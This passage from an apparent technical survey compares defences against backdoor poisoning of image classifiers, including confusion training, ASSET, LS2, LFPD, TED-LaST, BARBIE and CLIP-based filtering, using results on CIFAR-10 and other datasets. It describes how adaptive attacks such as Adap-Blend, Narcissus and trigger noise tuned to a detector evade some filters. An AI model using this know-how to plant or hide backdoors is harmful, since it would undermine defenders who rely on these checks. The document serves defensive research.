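Giving confusion training fewer clean images mainly increases the number of clean training examples it removes. With 250 clean images instead of 2,000 on CIFAR-10, it still removed the whole TaCT payload, 92.7% of Adap-Blend's and 84.3% of Adap-Patch's. But it also removed between 16.8% and 21.4% of the clean training examples in these three attacks, and 12.5% of the training examples when none were poisoned.

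Qi and colleagues explain that a small set represents the clean data less well, so the network can keep fitting clean images that differ from that set. The step that picks the target class must also have failed, because the filter removes 21.4% of the clean images. Each class is only a tenth of CIFAR-10, so the filter must be filtering at least three classes.

Even so, the three attacks succeeded against the retrained networks at most 2.1% of the time, and the networks' accuracy was at least 91.7%. CIFAR-10 has enough images to train an accurate network without a fifth of them. Removing the same share of a small data set might reduce accuracy more.

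A defender without trusted images could try to pick some out of the suspect data. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) describes a method that selected entirely clean images in 212 of 225 cases, in tests that included TaCT and both Adap attacks. The method first picks about 1% of the data (which would be 500 images on CIFAR-10), then expands the selection. The paper reports that very little poison got in when the selection grew to 10 or 20% of the data.

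### Sensitivity to the network

Confusion training needs a network that is easy to train. In Qi and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2 gave stable results, but VGG-16 and DenseNet-121 failed often, even though the researchers tuned the settings for each network. They blame VGG-16's lack of skip connections (shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers) and DenseNet-121's depth. The defender can still use a different network for the final model after cleaning the data with ResNet-18.

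Guo, Demontis and colleagues (2024), in *LFPD*, got much worse results with a different network, EfficientNetV2. They left confusion training at its default settings and chose the threshold that gave the largest gap between elimination and sacrifice rates, a choice that requires knowing which images are poisoned. Confusion training separated TaCT's payload perfectly, but against Adap-Blend it removed 78.6% of the payload and 58.9% of the clean images, and against Adap-Patch it removed 66.0% and 28.1%. Guo and colleagues attribute the difference to TaCT's more visible trigger. The settings could matter as much as the network, because nobody had tuned them for EfficientNetV2.

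Pan, Zeng and colleagues (2023) also found in *ASSET* that confusion training depends heavily on its settings, which they think suit low poison rates. When they poisoned half of CIFAR-10, it removed none of the 25,000 poisoned images in either the BadNets or the Blend attack. At a poison rate of 20%, it left only 16 of 10,000 poisoned images for BadNets but 3,659 for Blend. In Qi and colleagues' own tests, it also removed a somewhat smaller share of the poisoned images in both Adap attacks when the poison rate was very low, with 50 payload samples.

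### Attacks on confusion training

Breaking the link between content and labels could also break a backdoor that depends on the content. Qi and colleagues tested this with an all-to-all attack, in which the trigger changes each class's label to the next class's. With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, confusion training removed 86.6% of the payload and 2.2% of the clean images. The retrained network gave the attacker's label to 5.7% of triggered images.

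In this attack the trigger alone carries no information about the label, so the network must still have combined it with the content or memorised the poisoned images. It can combine the two because the confusion batches scramble labels only for images without the trigger. This suggests that the network doesn't forget the content completely, unlike in the simplified account above.

The trigger might also be easy to fit because it adds an unusual pattern to the image. Qi and colleagues therefore tried an attack triggered by rotating the image instead. Confusion training removed 83.6% of the payload and 2.8% of the clean images, and the attack then succeeded 7.2% of the time.

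Both attacks lowered the elimination rate, but neither installed a working backdoor after filtering. However, these were existing attacks chosen for a particular property, and their triggers were not optimised against confusion training. Qi and colleagues caution that the method has no security guarantee, and their theoretical analysis covers only a linear model that separates two classes.

Narcissus defeated confusion training, although it wasn't designed to. The attack optimises a faint pattern that the network treats as a strong feature of the target class, and adds it to correctly labelled images from that class. When Pan and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with only 25 poisoned images, confusion training removed none of them and the attack still succeeded 100% of the time. They explain that the trigger is closely tied to the target class's normal features, so when training on the confusion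 batches breaks the link between those features and the label, it also breaks the link between the trigger and the label.

*Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* tested CSO, the detector that suppresses a class's normal features in its search, against an attack that borrows those features. CSO remained effective even when the attack blended them in at a ratio of 0.8.

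### ASSET

Pan and colleagues' own method, ASSET, also needs clean images without labels, 1,000 of them in most tests. Instead of giving them wrong labels, it trains the detection model towards opposite goals on the clean set and the suspect set. It alternates between two steps:

1. Take a batch of known clean images and adjust the network to lower a loss.
2. Take a batch of suspect images and adjust the network to raise a loss.

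Clean images in the suspect set resemble those in the clean set, so the two steps roughly cancel for them. Nothing cancels the second step for poisoned images, so they end up with a high loss.

For the first step, the loss is the variance of the network's class scores,

$$\mathcal L_{var}=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(f_i(x)-\bar f(x)\big)^2,$$

where $k$ is the number of classes. Lowering it makes the scores equal, so the network gives each class the same probability. In the second step, ASSET raises the same loss if the suspect data have no labels, or cross-entropy if they do. With ten equally likely classes, cross-entropy is $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. Clean images should end up near this value and poisoned ones above it.

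This simple version works poorly when few images are poisoned. With 25 poisoned images in 50,000, only about one in 16 batches of 128 would contain a poisoned image, so the second step would work almost entirely on clean images. Long training is also a problem, because a large network eventually memorises both sets and gives every suspect image a high loss.

ASSET therefore adds an inner loop that picks out likely poison before each second step. It runs the images through an ordinarily trained network and feeds the outputs to a small two-layer network, which learns to output 0 for known clean images and 1 for suspect ones. Clean images in the suspect batch look like those in the clean set, so the small network can't confidently give them a 1. ASSET raises the loss only for the images with the most confident scores.

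To set the final threshold, ASSET fits a normal distribution to the half of the data with the lowest losses and flags anything extremely unlikely under it. Unlike SPECTRE, it doesn't need an estimate of how many images are poisoned, but it assumes that no more than half are.

Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, ASSET removed an average of 95.8% of the poisoned images and 1.5% of the clean ones. Its worst result was 90.7%, against an attack that slightly warps the image. It caught 92.0% of the Narcissus images, while none of the seven other detectors Pan and colleagues tested caught more than 12%. This reduced the Narcissus attack's success rate from 99.7% to 9.7%. When half the data were poisoned, ASSET missed 4 of the 25,000 poisoned images for BadNets and 8 for Blend. It also worked on networks trained without labels, where confusion training can't be used.

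Pan and colleagues' main tests don't include TaCT or either Adap attack. The inner loop relies on the outputs of an ordinarily trained network, and the Adap attacks make poisoned images less conspicuous in such a network. The loop only has to find a group with a higher proportion of poisoned images than the full data, so a small difference between poisoned and clean images may be enough. But good results on BadNets and Narcissus don't show that the loop would find such a group under the untested attacks.

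In the strongest test of ASSET against an attacker trying to evade it, the attacker had the defender's clean images and knew every network involved. The attacker trained a copy of the detection model and added noise to each poisoned image until its loss was low. When the defender then trained a new detection model on these images, it removed only 60.6% of the BadNets poisoned images, and the attack still succeeded 58.3% of the time. Using the flagged images to train the backdoor out of the final model reduced this to 3.2%. This extra step can lower accuracy when the filter flags many clean images. Against CL, where the filter had flagged 37.3% of them, accuracy fell from 93.9% to 71.2%.

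The noise was much less effective when the attacker used ResNet-18 and the defender used VGG-16. ASSET then removed at least 83.4% of the payload in every attack, and no attack succeeded more than 8.7% of the time. Keeping the detection model's architecture secret is therefore an easy precaution.

### LS2

Peng, Yang and colleagues, in *LS2*, kept the older filters and changed only the training labels. They start from label smoothing, a common technique in which a training label gives a small share $\alpha$ of the probability evenly to all $K$ classes. They show that this is equivalent to adding a penalty to the ordinary loss:

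$$\frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(W_y-W_k\big)\cdot f(x).$$

Here $f(x)$ is the image's representation, $y$ is its label and $W_k$ is the last layer's weights for class $k$. The penalty reduces the margin by which the label's class outscores the others. If every image has the same smoothing rate $\alpha$, the penalty pushes clean and poisoned images in a class equally hard in the same direction. But when Peng and colleagues assigned a rate of 0.1 to a random half of each class and 0.7 to the other half, each class visibly split into two clusters.

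LS2 uses this by choosing a separate smoothing rate for each image, based on how quickly the network learns its label. For the first ten epochs on CIFAR-10, it records the margin between the score for the image's label and the highest other score. It then rescales the average margins to smoothing rates between 0 and 0.2. In the Adap attacks, the payload samples are harder to learn than clean images because their labels don't match their content, so they get lower rates.

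For example, suppose clean images in a ten-class problem get a rate of 0.15 and poisoned ones 0.05. A network that fits these labels exactly gives the target class a score lead of about 4.1 for clean images and 5.3 for poisoned ones, before the scores are converted to probabilities. The last layer is linear, so images with different leads must have different representations.

The table gives the share of the payload that each filter removed on CIFAR-10, with 150 payload samples. "Fixed" means ordinary label smoothing with a rate of 0.1.

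| Filter | Adap-Blend, no smoothing | Adap-Blend, fixed | Adap-Blend, LS2 | Adap-Patch, no smoothing | Adap-Patch, fixed | Adap-Patch, LS2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.7% | 33.3% | 72.7% | 5.3% | 40.0% | 63.3% |
| Activation clustering | 0.0% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% | 7.3% |
| SCAn | 11.3% | 13.3% | 72.7% | 6.0% | 32.0% | 54.7% |
| SPECTRE | 2.6% | 66.7% | 82.0% | 4.0% | 78.0% | 80.0% |

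With LS2 and SPECTRE, the attacks succeeded only about 2.5% of the time after filtering. Activation clustering still failed with LS2, as it splits a class into two large groups even when the poison makes up only 3% of the class.

Fixed smoothing did surprisingly well with SPECTRE, even though it pushes clean and poisoned images equally hard. Smoothing also makes each class more compact, so the same distance between the two groups may stand out more against the spread of clean images. But fixed smoothing can also weaken the defence, as it did against SIG, an attack that puts faint stripes on correctly labelled images. SIG succeeded 0.5% of the time against SPECTRE alone, 73.3% with fixed smoothing added, and 0.5% with LS2 instead.

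LS2 itself needs no clean images, although SCAn still needs some. The defence reduced accuracy from 93.8% to 88.6% for Adap-Blend, and SPECTRE without smoothing accounted for 3.4 points of that drop. Peng and colleagues did not test TaCT.

To attack LS2, they looked for poison that the network learns at about the same speed as clean images. They chose SIG, divided its stripes into 16 squares and put only some of the squares on each training image, as in Adap-Blend. With half the squares on each of 150 poisoned images, LS2 and SPECTRE removed 60.0% of the poison, and the attack succeeded 12.5% of the time, compared with 41.7% without a filter. A stronger version with 500 poisoned images succeeded 83.7% of the time without a filter, but the defence removed 97.2% of the poison and cut the success rate to 4.7%. In these tests, the attacker could evade the defence only with a weak backdoor.

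### LFPD

Guo and colleagues' method, LFPD, relies on pixel details for separation. Payload and regularization samples carry the same trigger, so they should share some small details that ordinary images lack.

LFPD finds ten corner points in each image and compares the 20-by-20-pixel windows around them with those in another image. It counts a match when the closest window is less than half as far away as the second closest. The similarity $s_{ij}$ of two images is the number of matches divided by ten. The training loss then includes a penalty on the distance between similar images in representation space:

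$$\sum_i \mathcal L\big(f(x_i),y_i\big)+\beta\sum_{i,j}s_{ij}\,\big\|\phi(x_i)-\phi(x_j)\big\|,$$

where $\phi(x)$ is an image's representation and $\beta$ is 0.5. This pulls images with the same trigger together. To avoid merging ordinary classes, LFPD sets $s_{ij}$ to zero unless it is higher than the greatest similarity between clean images of the two classes.

The penalty lets the defender use the attacker's correctly labelled regularization samples. The network has to keep regularization samples from other classes near those classes to label them correctly. Because payload samples resemble these regularization samples, the penalty pulls the payload samples away from clean images of the target class.

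LFPD then uses known clean images to estimate each class's mean and covariance, and flags training images that are unlikely under the resulting normal distribution. It therefore needs clean images with labels, unlike confusion training, ASSET and LS2.

In Guo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10 with 150 payload samples, filtering with the retrained detection model removed every payload sample in TaCT and both Adap attacks, along with at most 0.3% of the clean images. They then trained the network to unlearn the flagged examples, which reduced the attack success rate to 0.1% for TaCT, 4.8% for Adap-Blend and 6.3% for Adap-Patch.

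These are the best removal rates of any method here, but the evidence for them is thin. The researchers chose LFPD's threshold using the true poison labels, as they did for confusion training, and tested only one data set, one network and one poison rate. Their version of Adap-Blend may also have been easier to detect than the original, since it succeeded 84.4% of the time with the training trigger. They also did not design an attack against LFPD. A trigger without sharp corners, such as smooth stripes or a slight rotation, might give the similarity measure little to match.

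### Separating the backdoor in the final model

Some recent methods change how the final model is trained, without first removing examples. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* groups confusion training with one of these methods, PDB, in which the defender installs a second backdoor to override the attacker's.

The newest defence of this kind is the removable-branch defence by Zhu and colleagues from August 2026. They also designed an attack to keep each poisoned image's features close to those of its clean version, but it failed against the defence and reduced the model's accuracy on clean images. The poisoned network classified only 75.6% of clean images correctly without the defence, compared with 90.0% with it, so a victim who checked the model's accuracy would probably have noticed a problem.

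## Detectors that look beyond final-layer clusters

Confusion training and the other methods in the previous section change how the detection model learns so that poisoned samples become separable from clean ones again. Other detectors look for signs of poisoning elsewhere, such as in a network's earlier layers, in a mismatch between an image and its label, or in the first few epochs of training.

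These detectors differ in what they examine. Filters check a training set before the final model is trained. Input screens test each input to a finished model and reject suspicious ones, but they leave the backdoor in place. Model detectors assess whether a trained network has a backdoor, often without access to its training data, and usually don't identify the poisoned images.

A detector that does one of these jobs well may fail at another. STRIP, for example, missed most of Adap-Patch's weakly triggered training images but caught nearly all of its test images. Even if a network passes inspection, its training data may still be poisoned, because another network might learn a backdoor from the same images.

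### Following an input through the layers

Mo and colleagues introduced topological evolution dynamics (TED) in 2024 to screen inputs. An attack may place triggered images among clean target-class images at the last hidden layer, but TED also checks each input's position at earlier layers. Xia and colleagues' results suggest that this could help, since the poison they hid at the last hidden layer was still easy to find at an earlier one.

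The defender needs a reference set of clean images, 200 per class in these tests. At each layer, TED sorts the reference images by their distance from the new input. It then finds the closest one that belongs to the class the network predicts for the input, and records its rank $K_l(x)$. A rank of 1 means that the input's nearest neighbour belongs to the predicted class. For a network with $N$ layers, the result is a list of ranks:

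$$\mathrm{TED}(x)=[K_1(x),K_2(x),\dots,K_N(x)].$$

An outlier detector learns what these lists look like for clean images and flags inputs with unusual lists. *TED++* (2025) describes a successor to TED and contrasts the original with detectors that measure distances at only a few layers.

The table shows made-up ranks for a five-layer network with ten classes and 2,000 reference images. The network classifies the first three images as birds and the fourth as a truck.

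| Layer | Clean bird | Plane, ordinary trigger | Plane, adaptive attack | Clean truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 15 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 40 | 18 | 15 |
| 3 | 2 | 120 | 14 | 12 |
| 4 | 1 | 30 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total change | 7 | 224 | 23 | 20 |

One in ten reference images is a bird, so a network that represented images at random would put the nearest bird at about rank 10. The clean bird starts near that rank and moves steadily closer to other birds. The plane with an ordinary trigger first moves away from birds. By the third layer, the network has detected its wings and fuselage, and 119 reference images are closer to it than the nearest bird. The trigger then outweighs those features, and at the last layer the plane's nearest neighbour is a bird. A detector that used only the last layer would find the same rank for both images.

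### Why the Adap attacks weakened TED

The third and fourth columns show the problem that Mo and colleagues found with TED. Its outlier detector learns from clean images of all classes together, so it has to accept every path that is normal for any class. Suppose the clean truck resembles a car, so cars are among its nearest neighbours until late in the network. A detector that accepts this truck will probably also accept the plane from the adaptive attack, even though no clean bird takes such a path.

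TED also gives every layer equal weight. In an adaptive attack, triggered images may differ only slightly from clean ones at each layer, and random variation at uninformative layers can hide these differences.

On CIFAR-10, TED caught about 57% of Adap-Blend's triggered images and 70% of Adap-Patch's. But the attacks did not always weaken it. On GTSRB, it caught about 96% of Adap-Blend's images but only 45% of Adap-Patch's.

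Mo and colleagues also tested TED on an attack that combined Adap-Blend's partial cartoon trigger with correctly labelled triggered images from classes the attack did not target, much like TaCT's cover samples. TED's F1 score on CIFAR-10 was 92.2% for this attack, compared with 69.4% for Adap-Blend. Random regularization samples may therefore hide an attack better than cover samples do, as Qi and colleagues' reasoning would predict. But the combined attack also poisoned 1% of the data, more than three times the rate in the original Adap-Blend, which may have made it easier to detect.

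### What TED-LaST added

TED-LaST (2025) makes two changes. The first, label-supervised tracking, trains a separate outlier detector for each class, using only clean images that the network assigns to that class. It compares the plane in the third column only with clean birds, so the truck no longer makes the plane's path look normal.

To justify this change, Mo and colleagues added up how much an image's rank changes from layer to layer, as in the last row of the table:

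$$\mathrm{CTD}(x)=\sum_{l=1}^{N-1}\big|K_{l+1}(x)-K_l(x)\big|.$$

In all the attacks they plotted, this total tended to be higher for triggered images than for clean images in the target class. They also tested training a class's detector on additional classes. Adding one unrelated class lowered its accuracy the most, and each further class lowered it by less.

The second change gives more weight to layers that separate the predicted class well. For each layer, TED-LaST links every reference image to its nearest neighbours and divides the images into those the network assigns to class $c$ and all others. It then computes the modularity of this division,

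$$Q_{l,c}=\sum_{i=1}^{2}\left[\frac{E_i}{m}-\left(\frac{k_i}{2m}\right)^2\right],$$

where $m$ is the total number of links, $E_i$ is the number inside group $i$, and $k_i$ is the number of link ends in that group. Modularity is the share of links that stay within a group, minus the share expected if the links were random. TED-LaST rescales these values so that the best layer for each class gets weight 1 and the worst gets weight 0, then multiplies each rank by its layer's weight.

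In the example, the first layer might get weight 0, because even a clean bird image's rank there is close to chance. The third layer, where the two images' ranks are 2 and 14, would get a larger weight. (The weights would have no effect if the outlier detector first rescaled every layer's ranks to the same spread.) In Mo and colleagues' tests, weighting helped most with the triggered images whose ranks changed least.

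### How TED-LaST performed

Mo and colleagues tested each attack with 1,000 triggered and 1,000 clean images, and aimed for a false alarm rate of 5%. They report F1 scores and precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The "caught" columns below are calculated from these two measures.

| Data | Attack | TED caught | TED F1 | TED-LaST caught | TED-LaST F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 57% | 69.4% | 93% | 93.7% |
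| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 70% | 79.3% | 91% | 92.9% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 96% | 95.4% | 97% | 96.7% |
| GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 45% | 60.1% | 99.9% | 98.0% |

TED-LaST's precision was at least 94% in all four tests, but half of the images had a trigger. If only one input in a hundred had a trigger, most of its alarms would be false. At the rates in the first row, about one alarm in seven would be correct.

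The comparison with STRIP is hard to reconcile with earlier work. Mo and colleagues' figures imply that STRIP caught about 1% of Adap-Patch's images on CIFAR-10, whereas Qi and colleagues found that it caught 99.9% of the triggered test images when they allowed about twice as many false alarms. The threshold alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The two teams may have used triggers of different strengths or different versions of STRIP.

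TED-LaST also needs many clean, correctly labeled images. At 200 per class, that is 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 8,600 for GTSRB. The tests cover only input screening, so they don't show whether TED-LaST could remove Adap-Blend's more weakly triggered payload samples from a training set.

### One trigger with several targets

Mo and colleagues also built a stronger attack by adding "target mapping", in which the same trigger leads to different target classes. In the simpler version, the target depends on the source class. For example, the trigger might make the model classify planes as birds and cats as trucks. In the other version, the target also depends on the trigger's strength, so a faint cartoon trigger leads to one class and a more solid one to another.

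The attack combines target mapping with partial training triggers and correctly labelled triggered images. The trigger alone therefore doesn't indicate a single target class, so the network must also use other information in the image. The attack's objective is a sum of three losses, but minimizing it amounts to ordinary training on the combined data, so an attacker who can only poison the training data could use this method.

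The table gives results for the full combination. The TED-LaST tests on ImageNet100, a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, used a much deeper network, ResNet-101.

| Data | Target depends on | Attack success | TED F1 | TED-LaST F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | source class | 79.0% | 67.1% | 91.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | source class and strength | 84.1% | 76.4% | 87.9% |
| GTSRB | source class | 100% | 95.1% | 97.2% |
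| GTSRB | source class and strength | 100% | 95.6% | 97.7% |
| ImageNet100 | source class | 88.8% | not reported | 95.5% |
| ImageNet100 | source class and strength | 88.8% | not reported | 97.2% |

The attack was stealthy only on CIFAR-10. On GTSRB, plain TED detected it well, and even SCAn had F1 scores of about 95%. Combining more of the tricks didn't always make the attack harder to detect. TED-LaST's lowest score on CIFAR-10, 85.6%, was against a version whose target depended on class and strength but that had no correctly labelled triggered images. On ImageNet100, its lowest score was 87.1%, against an attack with a single target class that used partial triggers and correctly labelled images. That attack is the closest to Adap-Blend of those tested on ImageNet100.

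The full combination may also have been fairly conspicuous because networks trained on it classified about 79% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 86.4% for a network with a plain square trigger in the same experiments.

Mo and colleagues did not test TaCT itself. The closest attack they tested chose the target label by source class and included correctly labelled triggered images from other classes, but it used no partial triggers. TED-LaST detected it with an F1 score of 94.6% on CIFAR-10 and 97.4% on GTSRB.

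None of these attacks adjusts the trigger to keep an image's ranks low at the layers TED-LaST weights most. A poison-only attacker might find that difficult, but an attacker who can alter the model has more options. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (2025) describes QURA, an attack that installs a backdoor by choosing how to round a network's weights during compression. TED performed poorly against it in most settings, possibly because the rounding spreads the backdoor's influence over all layers. That test used the original TED, so it is unclear whether TED-LaST would do better.

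### Judging a whole model

*BARBIE* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) addresses a harder situation, in which the defender has only the trained model and no images. It still looks for differences in latent representations, but it measures how strongly a representation affects the output instead of how far it is from others.

Their relative competition score starts with representations $v_b$ and $v_k$ from two classes. It is the smallest share of $v_k$ that, when mixed into $v_b$, changes the prediction from $b$ to $k$:

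$$\mathrm{RCS}_{b\to k}=\min\{\beta: f_c\big((1-\beta)v_b+\beta v_k\big)=k\},$$

where $f_c$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer. Suppose that part is linear and only the classes "bird" and "plane" matter. If a clean bird's representation favours "bird" by 3 points and a clean plane's favours "plane" by 3, the prediction changes at an even mixture, so the score is 0.5. A strong trigger might produce a representation that favours "bird" by 6 points. The mixture then has to be two thirds plane, for a score of 0.67. If the attacker has weakened the trigger's signal so that the lead is only 1.5, the score is 0.33.

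An unusually high or low score can therefore indicate a backdoor. An attacker who weakens the trigger's signal to avoid a high score may produce an unusually low one instead.

In a preliminary experiment on CIFAR-10, the average score for the target class was 0.52 in a clean VGG-16 network, 0.65 in one with an ordinary patch backdoor, and 0.35 in one with Adap-Patch. A source-specific patch attack lowered the source class's average score from 0.44 to 0.32. Each figure comes from a single network, so some of the differences could be due to chance variation between training runs.

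That experiment also used actual triggered images, which the defender wouldn't have, so BARBIE instead searches for two artificial representations of each class. The first represents the class as the network normally would, and the second also lowers the scores of all other classes, which should exaggerate a backdoor's effect. BARBIE computes competition scores from both and compares several summaries of those scores, such as averages and differences, with the range for clean models.

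Zhang and colleagues tested BARBIE on more than 10,000 models and 14 kinds of attack. They report an average detection rate of 99.98% against adaptive attacks. They also designed attacks against BARBIE, including one that penalises the difference between an image's representations with and without the trigger. The averages combine several attacks, so they don't show how well the finished detector handles Adap-Patch, Adap-Blend or TaCT individually. Like class subspace orthogonalization, BARBIE may give a defender reason to reject a model but doesn't help clean the data.

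### Using a model the attacker did not poison

A filter can also avoid the suspect network's representations by checking each label with an outside model. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* uses CLIP, a public model trained on images and their captions, which can classify images into named categories without further training. For an image $x$ with training label $y$, the filter computes

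$$S(x)=-\log p_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(y\mid x).$$

If CLIP gives "bird" a probability of 0.9 for a real bird, the score is about 0.1. If it gives "bird" a probability of 0.01 for a plane with a trigger, the score is 4.6. The filter flags the 10% of training images with the highest scores. To catch correctly labelled poison, it also trains a network on the suspect data for five epochs and flags the 10% of images whose labels that network predicts most confidently. The defender then retrains the suspect model on images that look clean by both measures and trains it to unlearn the flagged ones.

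This approach should in principle work against TaCT and the Adap attacks, because most of their payload samples have labels that don't match their content, even when the trigger is hidden in representation space. But the paper tests none of these attacks. The closest is the attack mentioned earlier that uses Adap-Blend's masking and fading. It is a variant of SIG, whose poisoned images are correctly labelled, so CLIP has no wrong labels to detect. The defence reduced its success rate from 95.9% to 2.4%, but that result is little evidence of how the defence would perform against a mislabelled payload with regularization samples.

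Peng and colleagues found that a network learns the Adap attacks' payload samples more slowly than clean images, so the confidence test would probably miss them and the filter would rely almost entirely on CLIP. CLIP would then have to be good at the task. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, standard CLIP was only 13.4% accurate, and one attack still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. With a version of CLIP that was 38.8% accurate, the attack's success rate fell to 2.6%.

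The same weakness could matter if the attacker had poisoned CLIP too. In one test, CLIP and the training data were poisoned with the same trigger and target class, and the defence still reduced attack success to 0.1%. The paper attributes this mainly to the trigger being simple enough to detect from the suspect network's confidence alone. An Adap trigger might be harder to find.

The fixed 10% threshold would also remove many clean images at a low poison rate. On CIFAR-10, the CLIP test alone flags 5,000 images, of which at most 150 could be Adap payload samples. The paper tests no poison rate below 1%.

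### Clusters early in training

In *CSC*, Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026) filter training data by clustering representations from the layer before the output, but during the first ten epochs instead of after training. They argue that a network learns the trigger sooner than ordinary features, so poisoned images form a separate cluster while most clean images are still in one large group.

After each of these epochs, CSC reduces the representations of all training images to a few dimensions and runs DBSCAN, a method that finds dense groups without a preset number of groups. CSC then flags clusters that contain either a single class or every class, unless they are the largest. It collects the flagged images from all ten epochs because clusters in any one early epoch are unstable.

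CSC relabels these images as an extra class rather than deleting them, then retrains only the network's last layer. The network should then assign triggered test images to the extra class instead of the attacker's target class.

Shi and colleagues tested Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, but not Adap-Patch or TaCT. CSC found 84.6% of the poisoned images, its lowest rate among ten attacks, and 98.2% of the images it flagged were poisoned. The attack's success rate fell from 90.3% to 0.0%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.0% to 94.3%.

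These results are good, but the attack seems to have been easier to detect than the original. Activation clustering found 81.2% of the poisoned images in the same comparison, whereas it had removed none of Adap-Blend's payload in Qi and colleagues' main experiment. A higher poison rate could explain the difference. Shi and colleagues varied the poison rate in a separate test, but only with other attacks and at rates of 1% or more.

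CSC's main assumption, which *FLARE* criticises in other filters, may also fail for the original Adap attacks. If the network learns their payload samples late, those samples may not form a separate cluster in the first ten epochs. Running CSC on the original Adap-Blend, with 0.3% of the data poisoned, would test this.

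## Why results differ between models, datasets and settings

In several tests, including CSC's, Adap-Blend was easier to detect than in the original experiments. The sharpest contradiction is between two studies by largely the same researchers. With the small ResNet-20 network, Qi and colleagues found that SPECTRE removed 6.9% of Adap-Blend's payload on CIFAR-10 and none of Adap-Patch's. When they compared confusion training with older filters, they used ResNet-18, and SPECTRE removed 90.2% of Adap-Blend's payload and 77.8% of Adap-Patch's. On GTSRB traffic signs, it removed none of either.

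In the same benchmark, SCAn removed none of TaCT's payload on CIFAR-10 but all of it on GTSRB, while SPECTRE did the reverse.

### The scores side by side

The table gives the share of the payload that each filter removed. "Payload" is the part of the training set that carries the trigger and the target label. A dagger means the filter also removed less than 80% of the ordinary attack named in the fifth column, so its failure is weak evidence about the effect of the adaptive design.

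The rows marked "benchmark" come from the confusion-training paper. They compare patch-trigger attacks with Trojan, an ordinary attack with a square patch like the one TaCT used in the original experiments. The last six rows come from Yang and colleagues, who gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned images. All other rows come from the original Adap paper. "Missed" means that SCAn did not identify the poisoned class.

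| Network | Data | Attack | Payload | Ordinary attack | Spectral signatures | Activation clustering | SCAn | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 0.3% | BadNets, 0.3% | 62.9% | 33.1% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 0.3% | K-trigger, 0.3% | 10.0%† | 0%† | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 0.3% | Blend, 0.3% | 13.3%† | 0%† | 0%† | 6.9% |
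| ResNet-20 | GTSRB | TaCT | 0.3% | Dynamic, 0.3% | 97.5% | 0%† | 0% | 0%† |
| ResNet-20 | GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 0.5% | BadNets, 0.5% | 74.4% | 0% | 35.6% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 0.3% | Blend, 0.3% | 43.0%† | 0% | 0%† | 0%† |
| ResNet-20 | Imagenette | Adap-Patch | 1% | single patch, 1% | 14.9%† | 0%† | 0%† | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | Imagenette | Adap-Blend | 0.3% | Blend, 0.3% | 7.1%† | 0%† | 0%† | 0% |
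| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 0.3% | none tested | 53.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 0.3% | none tested | 59.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 0.3% | none tested | 2.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 0.3% | none tested | 3.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, benchmark | CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 0.3% | Trojan, 0.3% | 25.3%† | 0%† | 0% | 100% |
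| ResNet-18, benchmark | CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 0.3% | Trojan, 0.3% | 1.1%† | 0%† | 0% | 77.8% |
| ResNet-18, benchmark | CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 0.3% | Blend, 0.3% | 51.6% | 0%† | 0% | 90.2% |
| ResNet-18, benchmark | GTSRB | TaCT | 0.5% | Trojan, 1% | 98.7% | 99.5% | 100% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, benchmark | GTSRB | Adap-Patch | 0.3% or 0.5% | Trojan, 1% | 64.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-18, benchmark | GTSRB | Adap-Blend | 0.3% or 0.5% | Blend, 1% | 43.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
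| ResNet-18, Yang | CIFAR-10 | TaCT | 2% | BadNets, 1% | – | – | missed† | 91.8% |
| ResNet-18, Yang | CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 1% | Blend, 1% | – | – | missed | 83.4% |
| ResNet-18, Yang | CIFAR-100 | TaCT | 0.5% | BadNets, 5% | – | – | missed | 85.2% |
| ResNet-18, Yang | CIFAR-100 | Adap-Blend | 1% | Blend, 1% | – | – | missed | 17.2%† |
| ResNet-18, Yang | Tiny ImageNet | TaCT | 0.2% | BadNets, 1% | – | – | missed | 89.0%† |
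| ResNet-18, Yang | Tiny ImageNet | Adap-Blend | 0.3% | Blend, 1% | – | – | missed | 56.0%† |

Activation clustering removed none of the Adap payload in any row, but only the GTSRB rows are evidence that the adaptive attacks evade it better than ordinary ones. In the other rows, it also missed the ordinary attack, or no ordinary attack was run. SCAn's results better support the original finding. In all five ResNet-18 settings, SCAn caught over 93% of plain Blend and missed Adap-Blend completely. Both attacks had the same payload in three of those settings.

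### Which classes SPECTRE cleans

SPECTRE's settings differed between the two Qi papers. In the original experiments, SPECTRE removed 225 images from only the highest-scoring class. In the benchmark, it removed 225 from each of the five highest-scoring CIFAR-10 classes, or 1,125 in all. This raised the share of clean images it deleted from about 0.5% to 2.0%.

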